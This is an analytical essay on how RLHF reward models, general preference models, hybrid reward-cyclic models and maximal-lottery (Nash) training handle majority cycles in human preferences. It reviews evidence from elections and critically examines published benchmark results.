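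With more than one dimension, cycles become possible again, but they are fairly rare when there are few options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters have spatial preferences of this kind. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options and 59% with 50. The same paper calls impartial culture highly unrealistic. A developer who compares 50 responses per prompt could still have reason to worry about cycles, though probably less than Liu and colleagues' asymptotic results suggest.

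### Elections and surveys

The largest body of evidence about real majorities comes from politics. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) examines surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 424,000 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with equal ratings as ties, and compared every pair of parties or candidates by majority. Cycles left no Condorcet winner in one of the 41 presidential elections (Peru in 2011) and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections.

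The Peruvian cycle is doubtful. To allow for sampling error, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents, and about 74% of the Peruvian samples had no such cycle. After a correction for under-represented groups of voters, none of them had one. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle that prevented a winner. Cycles below the Condorcet winner, which do not prevent a winner, were also rare, occurring in four elections.

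Other counts mostly agree. Van Deemen's 2014 survey of the literature found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%, but researchers are more likely to publish a case with a cycle than one without. A database of 189 ranked-choice elections in the United States contains one cycle, in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reconstructs voters' likely preferences in seven elections where they could approve several candidates, and finds a consistent majority order in six. However, Desai and Kalandrakis, cited by Barbaro and Kurella, found that most of 196 parliamentary elections had no strict Condorcet winner, although each had at least one party that no other party beat.

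Andrew Myers's analysis of 10,354 non-political polls on a public voting website may be more relevant to annotation, because many of the groups were small. He found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Under impartial culture, larger electorates should have slightly more cycles. We would expect a steep fall if most groups have a real majority order that small samples sometimes miss, but the larger polls may also have differed in other ways, such as the number of options.

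Elections are an imperfect guide to language models. Parties compete on a few familiar issues, and a survey rarely covers more than nine parties. An open-ended request may have hundreds of responses, which can differ in tone, length, accuracy, politics and much else. The election results do make it hard to argue that disagreement alone usually leads to cycles, since these electorates disagreed a great deal, but they provide less evidence about what happens when there are many options.

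### The missing count for language models

There seems to be no good published count of how often majorities of human annotators cycle over language models' responses. Such a count would need prompts with at least three responses, and several people would have to label every pair. It would also need more annotators than most projects hire, because a narrow majority is hard to distinguish from a tie. In the group of 20, 55% prefer C to A, and developers would need about 400 judgements of that pair for a majority of that size to be two standard errors from a tie.

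A dataset with four labels per pair, such as MultiPref, is much too small to measure how often majority cycles occur. If the same four people with consistent rankings judged all three pairs, a strict three-way cycle would be impossible. It would require three votes for each majority, or nine in total, but each ranking can supply at most two, or eight in total. If different people judged each pair, cycles could appear, but many would result from which people happened to judge which pair. Researchers would need to compare any observed rate with the rate expected by chance, which for three labellers is 5.6% if they rank at random and 25% if they guess on each pair.

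The cyclic datasets that researchers use do not show how often majority cycles occur. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds four sets of 216 to 363 examples each from UltraFeedback's ratings by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. In its example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Judging all three responses on honesty alone would give the ranking C, A, B, with no cycle. The procedure also keeps only triples that form a cycle, so the size of these sets does not indicate how common cycles are among people.

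The cycles in *Beyond Arrow* also don't indicate how often cycles occur among people, because its voters are performance measures. There are six measures, so each exam subject has 20 possible sets of three in which to search for a cycle. Cycle rates for language models used as judges measure only how consistent a single judge is.

### When every pair has one label

Standard training can contradict majorities even when they form a consistent order. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that it works as well as it does because the way developers collect labels avoids this problem. They assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair of responses to a prompt. The labeller can differ from pair to pair, and the labels may form a cycle. They prove that, under this condition, reward training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always gives a Condorcet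 winner the highest score.

When each pair has only one label, every win rate is 0% or 100%, as it is when developers keep only the majority's choice. The fitted scores therefore follow the Copeland rule again. A Condorcet winner wins all its comparisons, so it ranks first, provided that a penalty on large scores keeps its reward finite.

The weakness of this result is that one person's label counts as the "majority" on each pair. In Liu and colleagues' example of five annotators, everyone prefers X to Y, but the group prefers Z to both by 60% to 40%. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, with a separate draw for each, Z wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. X wins both of its own 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle even though the group has none. The theorem holds in every case because it concerns the winner according to the labels, which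 need not be the response the group prefers.

The assumption is more plausible for some datasets than for others. A second label on a pair costs as much as the first, so many developers do collect only one. Many public datasets also contain just two responses per prompt, which makes a cycle impossible, so the theorem adds little. For larger sets of responses, Xiao and colleagues cite a procedure in which OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, producing 6 to 36 comparisons. They argue that cycles can occur there because labellers don't have to give a strict ranking. But if one person does rank the whole batch, the comparisons cannot form a cycle, and training recovers that person's order regardless of what the rest of the group prefers.

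The theorem also treats each prompt separately, while a real reward model scores responses to all prompts with one network. If two users ask almost the same question and two labellers disagree about almost the same pair of answers, the network will probably learn scores that fall between their labels. The data then behave more like percentages, and the scores move back towards the Borda ranking. The proof doesn't establish how far this happens, which would have to be measured.

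Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of standard training "largely incidental", because it depends on developers being unwilling to pay for more than one label per pair. For developers who do collect several, the researchers recommend training on the majority's choice. This method satisfies Pareto optimality as well as the majority conditions if every labeller provides a complete ranking and the scores can be chosen freely.

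## Preference models built to hold a cycle

A reward model scores each response separately, so its predicted preferences always follow a ranking. The simplest way to remove this constraint is to train a language model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. Its predictions for A against B, B against C, and C against A don't have to fit a ranking, so it can represent a cycle.

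In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Yifan Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to build such a model. Jiang and colleagues joined the prompt and the two responses into one input, separated by markers, and trained a classifier on the last token. Munos and colleagues, who were comparing summaries, prompted a language model to act as an expert rater and answer 1 or 2. They then took the preference from the value the model gave to one chosen token.

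When a model reads two responses together, its prediction can change if they swap places, because a language model treats earlier and later text differently. Zhang and colleagues say that shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but leaves the output highly asymmetric. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that people prefer A to B when A comes first, and 56% when B comes first. A developer could average these to get 63%, but that takes two calls to the model for every pair.

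The number of calls also grows with the square of the number of responses. Comparing 5 responses in both orders takes 20 calls, and comparing 64 takes 4,032, whereas a reward model needs only one call per response. This matters because many training methods sample several responses to each prompt and compare them all.

### A vector for each response

The *general preference model* (GPM), which Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps the low cost of a reward model but can still represent a cycle. It reads each response once and gives it a vector, a short list of numbers, in place of a single score. A fixed formula then compares any two vectors. In the smallest version a response has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its score against a rival with numbers *a′* and *b′* is

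$$s(y \succ y') = a\,b' - b\,a'$$

The logistic function turns this score into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the score, so the predictions for the two orders always add up to 100%. A response compared with itself scores zero, which gives a probability of 50%.

The formula is easier to follow as geometry. If we draw each vector as an arrow from the origin, the score equals the product of the two lengths and the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. A response therefore beats every rival whose arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own, and for arrows of a given length it does so most strongly at a quarter turn. (Some of the paper's formulas have the opposite sign, which only makes the wins run clockwise.)

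Three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, make a cycle, with A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, so scaling the scores by 0.80 gives A a score of 0.693 against B. This is the natural logarithm of 2, which means odds of two to one and a probability of two thirds. B has the same score against C, and C has the same score against A because another 120 degrees leads from C back to A. These probabilities match the majorities in the three-voter example.

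The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has *b* = 1 and *a* equal to its reward, so the score is the difference between the two rewards. A cycle needs arrows that surround the origin. Here the arrows all end on one horizontal line above the origin, so they point into the same half of the plane, and going round from one to the next never leads back to the start.

For the group of 20, arrows of different lengths are enough. If A, B and C are still 120 degrees apart but have lengths of 0.89, 1.80 and 0.26, the model predicts 80% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 55% for C over A.

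The version that Zhang and colleagues train is slightly more restricted. It fixes every vector at length one to keep training stable, and a separate component, the *scale gate*, computes the scaling from the prompt. With only two numbers per response, this model could still predict which response the majority prefers in each pair, but not the group's exact percentages. The three scores in a cycle are proportional to the sines of three angles that add up to a full turn, so the largest must be smaller than the other two combined, as with the sides of a triangle. The group's percentages require scores of 1.39, 0.41 and 0.20, and the first is larger than the other two combined.

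Longer vectors remove this restriction. A response can have four, six or eight numbers, which the model treats as coordinates in two, three or four planes. Each plane has its own scale, and the model adds the scores from all the planes. Only the whole vector must have length one, so a response can have a short arrow in one plane and a long one in another. Four numbers are enough to reproduce the group of 20 exactly.

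Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough planes, this form can reproduce any finite table of pairwise preferences. Their proof gives each response its own plane, and the score for any two responses comes half from one's plane and half from the other's. This takes 2*n* numbers per vector for *n* responses, while the models they train have between two and eight. The proof doesn't show that a network with eight numbers per response can fit people's preferences among thousands of responses, or that training would find vectors that do.

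The idea is older than language models. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the GPM in reinforcement learning, traces it to work on utility theory that generalized von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk to allow cyclic preferences. That work replaced the single utility function with a function that compares two options and changes sign when they are swapped.

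### The cyclic test

To find out whether the GPM could learn a cycle as well as represent one, Zhang and colleagues trained it on the four sets of cycles that they had built from UltraFeedback's ratings. Each set has a few hundred examples and uses three of the dataset's four criteria. They started from Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model from it for comparison. Accuracy here means the share of comparisons that a model predicts correctly:

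| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley–Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

The GPM clearly learned these cycles. The abstract's claim that any Bradley–Terry model "behaves like a random guess" on such data fits only one of the four results. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so no reward model can score above 66.7% on complete triples. Three of the reward models came within about five points of that limit. That limit is a better baseline than 50%, and the GPM beat it by about 33 points.

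The phrase has some basis, though. As with the three-voter cycle, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. In practice the rewards will differ slightly, and whichever order they form will agree with one or two of the three comparisons. If these two outcomes were equally common, the accuracy would be 50%. An accuracy of about 62% on complete triples means the order agreed with two comparisons in 85% to 89% of cases. Perhaps some criteria tend to go with features the reward model could recognize.

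How well the GPM's perfect score predicts its performance on new data depends on which comparisons it had already seen. Zhang and colleagues describe the split between training and test only in a parenthesis, where they say they tested on the training dataset but with "different comparison pairs". Their appendix explains how they built the cycles but not how they split the data. If they trained on two comparisons from each triple and tested on the third, a reward model that had learned that A beats B and B beats C would predict that A beats C and get the test comparison wrong. Its accuracy should then have been close to zero, but it was 62%.

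The reward models' results look more like those of a test on whole triples. If so, much of the test material may have been in the GPM's training data. Training made 50 passes over that data, which is probably enough for a network with two billion parameters to memorize a few hundred comparisons. The test is therefore good evidence that the GPM can represent many cycles at once, but weaker evidence that it could predict a cycle among responses it had never seen.

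### Cycles across criteria

The test also provides little evidence about majorities, because its cycles run across criteria, not people. According to SourcePulse's *UltraFeedback by OpenBMB*, an online listing of the dataset, GPT-4 rated some 256,000 responses by 17 language models. The cycles therefore reflect the opinions of one language model rather than a group.

Zhang and colleagues argue in their appendix that cycles also appear when the criteria stay the same. They give two examples from UltraFeedback, one of which asks for the history and significance of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson. These are the ratings of its three responses, out of five:

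| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

They suggest that people could prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because C describes a different institution, and C to A because C is thorough. The ratings don't support this cycle. C has the highest total, beats B on three of the four criteria, and beats A on two while losing on one. The cycle appears only because the explanation switches from "some evaluators" to "others" between pairs. In the second example, about a school cooking competition, the proposed cycle has A beating B, but B is rated higher on three of the four criteria.

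A group whose members cared about different things could still have the cycle they describe, but UltraFeedback's ratings can't show that one does.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons, and treats disagreement between annotators as a separate failure of the Bradley–Terry model. It also cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels from a mixed group can't reveal what kinds of annotators the group contains. Identifying them takes rankings of at least three responses. Even if a GPM trained on pairwise labels reproduced a cycle perfectly, its developers therefore wouldn't know whether the cycle came from factions among the annotators or from annotators who all change criteria in the same way.

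### Adding a reward to the vectors

Most preferences probably mix order and cycles. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Yucong Huang and colleagues compare them to the board game Stratego, in which a piece of higher rank usually captures one of lower rank. The marshal, the highest piece, captures the miner, but the miner can defuse a mine and the mine destroys the marshal, so no ranking can account for all three results.

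Their *hybrid reward-cyclic model* gives each response both a reward and a vector. The score of one response against another is the difference between their rewards plus a GPM score from their vectors:

$$s(y \succ y') = r(y) - r(y') + s_{\mathrm{GPM}}(y \succ y')$$

The justification is a theorem from Balduzzi and colleagues' work on games. Any comparison score that changes sign when its two options swap places splits into an ordered part and a cyclic part. If *f* is a response's average score against the whole population of responses, the ordered part of a comparison is the difference between the two responses' values of *f*, and the cyclic part is the remainder. Each response's cyclic part averages zero against the population because *f* already accounts for its overall advantage. For a fixed population, this is the only split that meets these conditions.

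For the group of 20, with A, B and C counting equally, *f* is 0.40 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.33 for B. The split looks like this, with the group's majorities written as log-odds:

| Comparison | Majority | Log-odds | Ordered part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| B over C | 60% | 0.41 | −0.26 | 0.66 |
| C over A | 55% | 0.20 | −0.46 | 0.66 |

Apart from rounding, the last two columns add up to the log-odds. The ordered part ranks the responses A, C, B, the same order that Bradley–Terry training gives. The cyclic part adds the same amount to every step round the cycle and reverses the two comparisons that the ordered part gets wrong. Because these amounts are equal, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart can produce them, with a scale of 0.77. The hybrid model can therefore reproduce this group's preferences exactly with a reward and two more numbers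 per response, while a GPM with fixed-length vectors needs four numbers per response.

The average used to compute *f* depends on which rival responses are in the population, so near-copies of one response can change the order, as they can with Borda scores. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the ordered part as a response's true quality and the cyclic part as a correction for taste.

In a trained model, the vectors represent only the cyclic part if they average to zero across responses. Huang and colleagues assume this in their theory, and they checked it in a hybrid model they trained from Gemma-2B. The average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), with length 0.53. Vectors spread evenly round the circle would average to zero, and identical vectors would have an average of length one. The assumption therefore fails in this model, and Huang and colleagues accept that the vector part may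 capture some of the order.

This happens because the GPM score can itself contain terms that work exactly like rewards. If we write each vector as the average vector plus a deviation, the GPM score becomes the score between the two deviations plus a term for each response that depends only on that response and the average. Training adjusts only the total score, so part of the order can end up in these terms instead of the trained reward. The total predictions can still be accurate, but a developer who looked only at the trained rewards would miss that part of the order and could overestimate how much of the data was cyclic. Subtracting the average vector and moving its contribution to the reward would correct this.

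### A response that beats the whole cycle

Huang and colleagues' main objection to the GPM concerns a common case in which some responses form a cycle but another response beats them all. In Liu and colleagues' example, a fourth response beats all three responses in a cycle. A GPM with two numbers per response can't represent these preferences.

A response beats only those rivals whose arrows lie within half a turn counterclockwise from its own. If it beat every member of the cycle, all of their arrows would lie in that half-circle. Going counterclockwise through the half-circle, each arrow beats all the arrows that come after it. The first member would therefore beat all the others, so they could not form a cycle. The lengths of the arrows don't affect this argument.

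A model with two numbers per response also can't represent a cycle whose members all beat some other response. The group of 20 would produce such a cycle if it had a fourth answer that everybody ranked last. More generally, the responses that any one response beats in such a model must form a consistent order.

A model can represent both a cycle and a dominant response that beats every member of it by using four numbers per response, which form a vector in each of two planes. In the first plane, the members' vectors can surround the origin while the dominant response's vector is zero. In the second, the members can all share one vector, which doesn't affect comparisons between them, and the dominant response's vector can lie a quarter turn before it. The dominant response then beats every member by the same amount, and the cycle stays intact. The hybrid model does this with three numbers,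 a reward and a two-dimensional vector, because a high enough reward lets the dominant response win whatever the vectors contribute.

Huang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, for a GPM with any fixed number of planes, some cycle leaves no room for a dominant response. Their proof spaces the members of a cycle evenly round the circle, repeats that arrangement in every plane, and shows that no response can then beat all of them if the cycle is long enough. The proof covers only that arrangement. Their two-plane construction represents the same cycle together with a dominant response by moving the cycle into a single plane. The claim may be true of more complicated patterns of wins, but this proof doesn't establish it. The result that two numbers are too few to represent a cycle together with a dominant response still holds.

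They tested the argument on new data from UltraFeedback. Each prompt had four responses. Three formed a cycle across criteria, and the fourth beat all three on the chosen criteria. Accuracy rose in two stages, from about 50% to about 75% and then towards 100%.

The 75% follows from counting the pairs. Four responses make six pairs, of which three involve the dominant response and three belong to the cycle. A model that has learned only which response is dominant gets the first three right and about half of the others, which is 4.5 out of 6. We would expect the same result on average from a reward model, since its best fit puts the dominant response on top and gives the other three equal rewards. Accuracy has to rise above 75% to suggest that a model is learning more than this, and above 83%, or five pairs out of six, to exceed what a ranking can achieve.

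According to Huang and colleagues, the hybrid model learned to recognize the dominant response faster than a GPM with four numbers and finished with higher accuracy. The GPM with two numbers failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. It could get at most five of the six pairs right, no more than a ranking could. Four numbers are enough to represent the data perfectly, so the hybrid model's advantage over the larger GPM must have a different explanation. The most likely one is that the hybrid model has a built-in place for the order, whereas the GPM has to find one during training. That would be useful in practice, although the paper gives only approximate accuracies for this test.

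### Results on ordinary preference data

Whether these models predict ordinary preferences better matters more to a developer, since datasets full of cycles are easy to construct. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models and GPMs on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. With Gemma-2B, average accuracy was 74.85% for the Bradley–Terry model and 82.29% for the best GPM, which used six numbers per response. Most of the gain came from the two chat categories, which each improved by about 12 points, while accuracy on safety fell slightly. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the Bradley–Terry model scored 90.56% and the best GPM scored 91.90%.

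These gains can't come from cycles in the test, because each RewardBench item has only two responses. The GPM may have gained from fitting inconsistent training labels more closely, but it also has more outputs than a reward model and adjusts its scale to the prompt. Either of these differences could improve accuracy even on data with a consistent order.

The large gain with Gemma-2B also owes a good deal to a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same base models and similar training settings:

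| Base model | Experiment | Bradley–Terry | GPM, 2 numbers | Hybrid, 2 + 1 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85% | 80.33% | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76% | 80.99% | 82.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56% | 91.37% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46% | 91.14% | 91.84% |

The two-number GPM scored about the same in both experiments, but the Gemma-2B reward model did almost five points better in the repetition, so the GPM's lead fell from 5.5 points to 1.2. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues divided every model's score by 0.1 before computing the loss, which makes a given gap between two responses' scores count ten times as much. Zhang and colleagues give the loss for their reward model in the cyclic test without this factor. If they also left it out on RewardBench, the two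 reward models were trained under quite different conditions.

Details of the GPM's design matter about as much as the choice between a GPM and a reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested the GPM without the scale gate, without the fixed vector length, and without both. With Llama-3.1-8B and eight numbers per response, the complete GPM scored 91.90%, and the three reduced versions scored between 90.39% and 90.77%. The Bradley–Terry reward model scored 90.56%, which is within that range.

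Huang and colleagues' main benchmark is RewardBench 2, which usually asks a model to find the one correct response among four. A separate domain, called Ties, has questions with several equally valid answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Domain | Bradley–Terry | GPM, 2 numbers | Hybrid, 2 + 1 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 64.63% | 66.53% | 68.42% |
| Precise instruction following | 34.38% | 33.75% | 35.00% |
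| Maths | 64.48% | 62.30% | 60.11% |
| Safety | 92.67% | 92.22% | 92.89% |
| Focus | 90.91% | 94.14% | 94.75% |
| Ties | 73.53% | 71.57% | 74.51% |
| Average | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The GPM's average was nearly the same as the reward model's, and it was lower, at 69.69%, with four numbers per response. The hybrid model led by 0.85 points. It did better on factuality and focus and worse on maths. The order was similar with Gemma-2B, where the reward model scored 55.93%, the better GPM 56.40% and the hybrid 57.63%.

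A lead of 0.85 points is too small to mean much without repeated training runs. The percentages in the table are consistent with a benchmark of about 1,900 prompts, which would give each average a standard error of around 1.2 points. The uncertainty in the difference between models could be smaller because they answer the same prompts, but the hybrid's variants differ from each other by similar amounts. When Huang and colleagues removed the fixed vector length from the version with four numbers and a reward, its average rose from 70.67% to 71.25%, which is higher than any model in the table. The same change lowered the smaller version's score by almost a point.

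Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties domain, where they see evidence that the hybrid can handle equally good answers without ranking them arbitrarily. The percentages there are consistent with a set of 102 prompts. If the set is that size, the hybrid would have answered 76 prompts correctly and the reward model 75. With Gemma-2B, the hybrid would lead by two prompts.

A model can also gain little on RewardBench 2 from representing a cycle. In most of its domains, one response is correct and should beat the other three, so it is a Condorcet winner by design. A cycle among the three wrong responses would not affect the result. The benchmark is closer to a test of whether a model can rank a dominant response first. The hybrid's separate reward should help with this, but an ordinary reward model already does it.

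A more direct test would be to sample several responses to each of a set of ordinary prompts and count how often a trained GPM predicts a cycle among three of them. Groups of people could then judge every pair in those triples to show whether their majority preferences form the same cycles. If so, the GPM would be capturing a pattern in human preferences that a reward model has to miss; otherwise, the predicted cycles would be errors that a reward model cannot make.

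## Answering a cycle with a lottery over responses

If the chatbot always gave the same answer, a majority of the 20 people would prefer a different one: 11 prefer C to A, 12 prefer B to C, and 16 prefer A to B. This happens in any group with no Condorcet winner and no tied pairs, because every answer loses to at least one other.

A maximal lottery avoids this by drawing the answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival, whether a fixed answer or another lottery, can win a majority. To compare a lottery with a rival, we draw one answer from each and ask what share of the group prefers the first, counting identical answers as a tie. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn, and mention that others have since rediscovered it in voting theory and machine learning.

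### The margin game

The easiest way to find a maximal lottery is to imagine two players who each pick an answer without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins the majority margin, which is the number of people who prefer the first player's answer minus the number who prefer the second's. The second player loses the same amount. For the group of 20, the first player's winnings are:

| First player picks | Second picks A | Second picks B | Second picks C |
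|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +12 | −2 |
| B | −12 | 0 | +4 |
| C | +2 | −4 | 0 |

This is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. An opponent can exploit a player who always picks the same answer, but not one who randomizes in the right proportions. If *M* is the table of margins, a lottery *p* is maximal when

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{y'} p(y)\,M(y,y')\,q(y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q$$

so that its expected winnings are never negative. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. If both players use one, neither can gain by changing, which makes the pair a *Nash equilibrium*. For a long list of answers a computer can find the lottery by linear programming, and it is unique unless some of the margins happen to tie.

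We can solve a three-way cycle by hand, because the lottery has to break even against each answer. Against A, the lottery wins 2 when it draws C and loses 12 when it draws B, so C must be six times as likely as B. Against C, it wins 4 when it draws B and loses 2 when it draws A, so A must be twice as likely as B. The probabilities are therefore 2/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 6/9 for C. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 4 for A, 2 for B and 12 for C.

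| Rival | Lottery draws A (2/9) | Lottery draws B (1/9) | Lottery draws C (6/9) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −12 | +2 | 0 |
| B | +12 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| C | −2 | +4 | 0 | 0 |

No single answer or mixture of the three answers beats this lottery. That depends on the exact proportions. If the chatbot instead wrote each answer a third of the time, A would beat that policy by 58% to 42%.

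An answer's weight in the lottery is a poor guide to how much people like it. C gets two thirds of the probability, even though only seven people rank it first and eight rank it last, because A beats B by a wide margin and only C beats A. If 17 people preferred A to B instead of 16, and the other two majorities stayed the same, C's share would rise to 70% and A's would fall to 20%.

A fully optimized reward model would always choose A, which loses to C by 45% to 55%. The lottery's advantage is that nothing beats it, although it only ties with A. By other standards, A is the better choice. Always writing A gives 45% of the group their favourite answer and 20% their least favourite, while the lottery gives people their favourite 36% of the time and their least favourite equally often. Choosing the lottery means caring more about whether a majority could demand a change than about how highly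 people rank the answer they get.

The lottery handles duplicates better than ordinary reward training, where five versions of C were enough to put B in first place. In a maximal lottery, exact copies of C would split its 67%, however many there were. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still change the lottery. If 51% of people preferred a paraphrase to the original C, and the two did equally well against A and B, the paraphrase would take the whole 67%.

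### Training a model to draw lots

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) is a family of methods that train a policy towards this equilibrium, usually by having a model compete with itself. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the maximal lottery solves the NLHF objective when there is no penalty for diverging from the reference model. The result requires that people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random. The paper also tests the idea on invented populations with preferences about colours.

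The researchers asked a language model for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue (R, G and B), in a one-word answer format. They used three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model without instruction tuning. They trained one copy as a reward model, another as a policy using the reward model's scores, and the third as a policy using self-play. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and then a person, whose ranking decided the winner.

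| Population | Majorities | Standard training | Lottery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people rank R, G, B and three rank B, R, G | B beats both others | R, probability close to 1 | B, probability close to 1 |
| The same people, without G | B beats R | B, with R near 0 | B, probability close to 1 |
| One each of R, G, B; G, B, R; and B, R, G | Cycle | G, probability 1 | About 33% each |

The first population has the same pattern of rankings as Liu and colleagues' five annotators, so R has the highest Borda score although B is the Condorcet winner. Without G, the only comparison is between B and R, and standard training follows the majority, which prefers B. Adding G changes the model's answer to R, even though G is nobody's favourite colour. In the cycle, the three colours should have equal rewards, and the researchers attribute the model's choice of G to chance.

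The results match the theory, but they don't show that lottery training would work as well on real data. The researchers looked up each pair's win rate in the dataset to train the self-play policy, instead of using a learned preference model, while the standard policy used a trained reward model. Neither run penalized the policy for moving away from the original model. With a penalty, the standard policy would have stayed closer to its starting point in the cycle. The researchers accept this, but object that the starting point does not necessarily reflect anyone's preferences.

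The even split in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks. To keep the self-play policy exploring, the researchers rewarded varied output and made 10% of each training batch an even sample of the three colours. Both measures push the policy towards equal probabilities, which are also the correct answer for a symmetrical cycle. They can't have dominated training altogether, since the policy still settled on B for the other populations. A lopsided cycle, such as that of the group of 20, would be a better test, because exploration alone would not produce the correct lottery of about 22% A, 11% B and 67% C.

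The paper concludes from the second population that maximal lotteries satisfy *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that a third option should not affect the choice between two others. This holds for G because G lies outside the Smith set, but it does not hold for every option. In the group of 20, C beats A by 11 to 9, so the lottery always picks C when B is removed, but it picks A 22% of the time when B is present.

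The claim rests on a narrower theorem by Brandl and Brandt. Kenneth Arrow had shown that no deterministic rule for three or more options can satisfy independence, respect unanimous preferences and avoid giving one person all the power. Brandl and Brandt proved that, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, exactly one way of ranking lotteries satisfies independence, respects unanimity and treats everyone equally, and it ranks the maximal lottery first. Independence here means that B cannot change how the group ranks A against C, though B can still change how often the lottery picks A.

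### When the equilibrium mixes

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair ties, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner. Without a Condorcet winner, the policy mixes at least three responses. Like the earlier analysis of reward models, this result applies in the limit where the penalty for deviating from the reference model approaches zero.

A Condorcet winner beats any mixture that includes another response, so it is the only equilibrium when it exists. When there isn't one, each response on its own loses to some other response. A mixture of only two responses also loses to whichever of them beats the other, because it ties when it draws the stronger response and loses when it draws the weaker one.

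They also prove that the equilibrium never uses a response outside the Smith set. Suppose that a lottery sometimes did. A rival could copy the lottery but draw again whenever the result fell outside the set. On average, the rival would tie when the original lottery drew a member of the set and win when it drew anything else, so the original could not be maximal. (If the lottery never drew a member, any member would beat it.)

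A response can belong to the Smith set and still get no probability in the equilibrium. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, and a fourth beats one of them and loses to the other two. Every win is by two thirds to one third. All four responses belong to the Smith set, but the equilibrium gives a third of the probability to each of the first three and none to the fourth, which would win only 44% of the time against that mixture.

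Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it can do so only when majority preferences form a cycle among the top responses. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, at equilibrium the model always gives that response, and its output doesn't reflect the preferences of the other 49%. Nobody knows how often such cycles occur with real annotators.

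### Other payoffs and imperfect preference models

Margins are not the only reasonable payoffs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, analyze games in which the payoff is some function Ψ of the share *t* of people who prefer one response to another. A method is *Smith consistent* if its equilibrium only ever uses members of the Smith set. They prove that, for any Ψ that is continuous at one half, the method is Smith consistent exactly when

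$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(1/2) \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi(t) < \Psi(1/2) \text{ for all } t < 1/2$$

The first condition makes the game symmetrical between the players, and the second makes losing a majority worse than a tie. Margins satisfy both. So do log-odds, which give a generalization of the usual RLHF objective to groups that don't follow a Bradley–Terry model. A payoff that records only which side has the majority is not continuous at one half, but Shi and colleagues show that a symmetrical version is Smith consistent too. For the group of 20, these payoffs lead to different lotteries:

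| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority margin | 22% | 11% | 67% |
| Log-odds | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Winning side only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

All three responses belong to the Smith set, so all of these lotteries satisfy Smith consistency. Choosing among them depends on how much a large majority should count compared with a narrow one.

The theorem is also useful in practice, because a trained preference model's predictions distort the true percentages. When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is still correct as long as the model puts every majority on the right side of one half and predicts a tie when it compares a response with itself.

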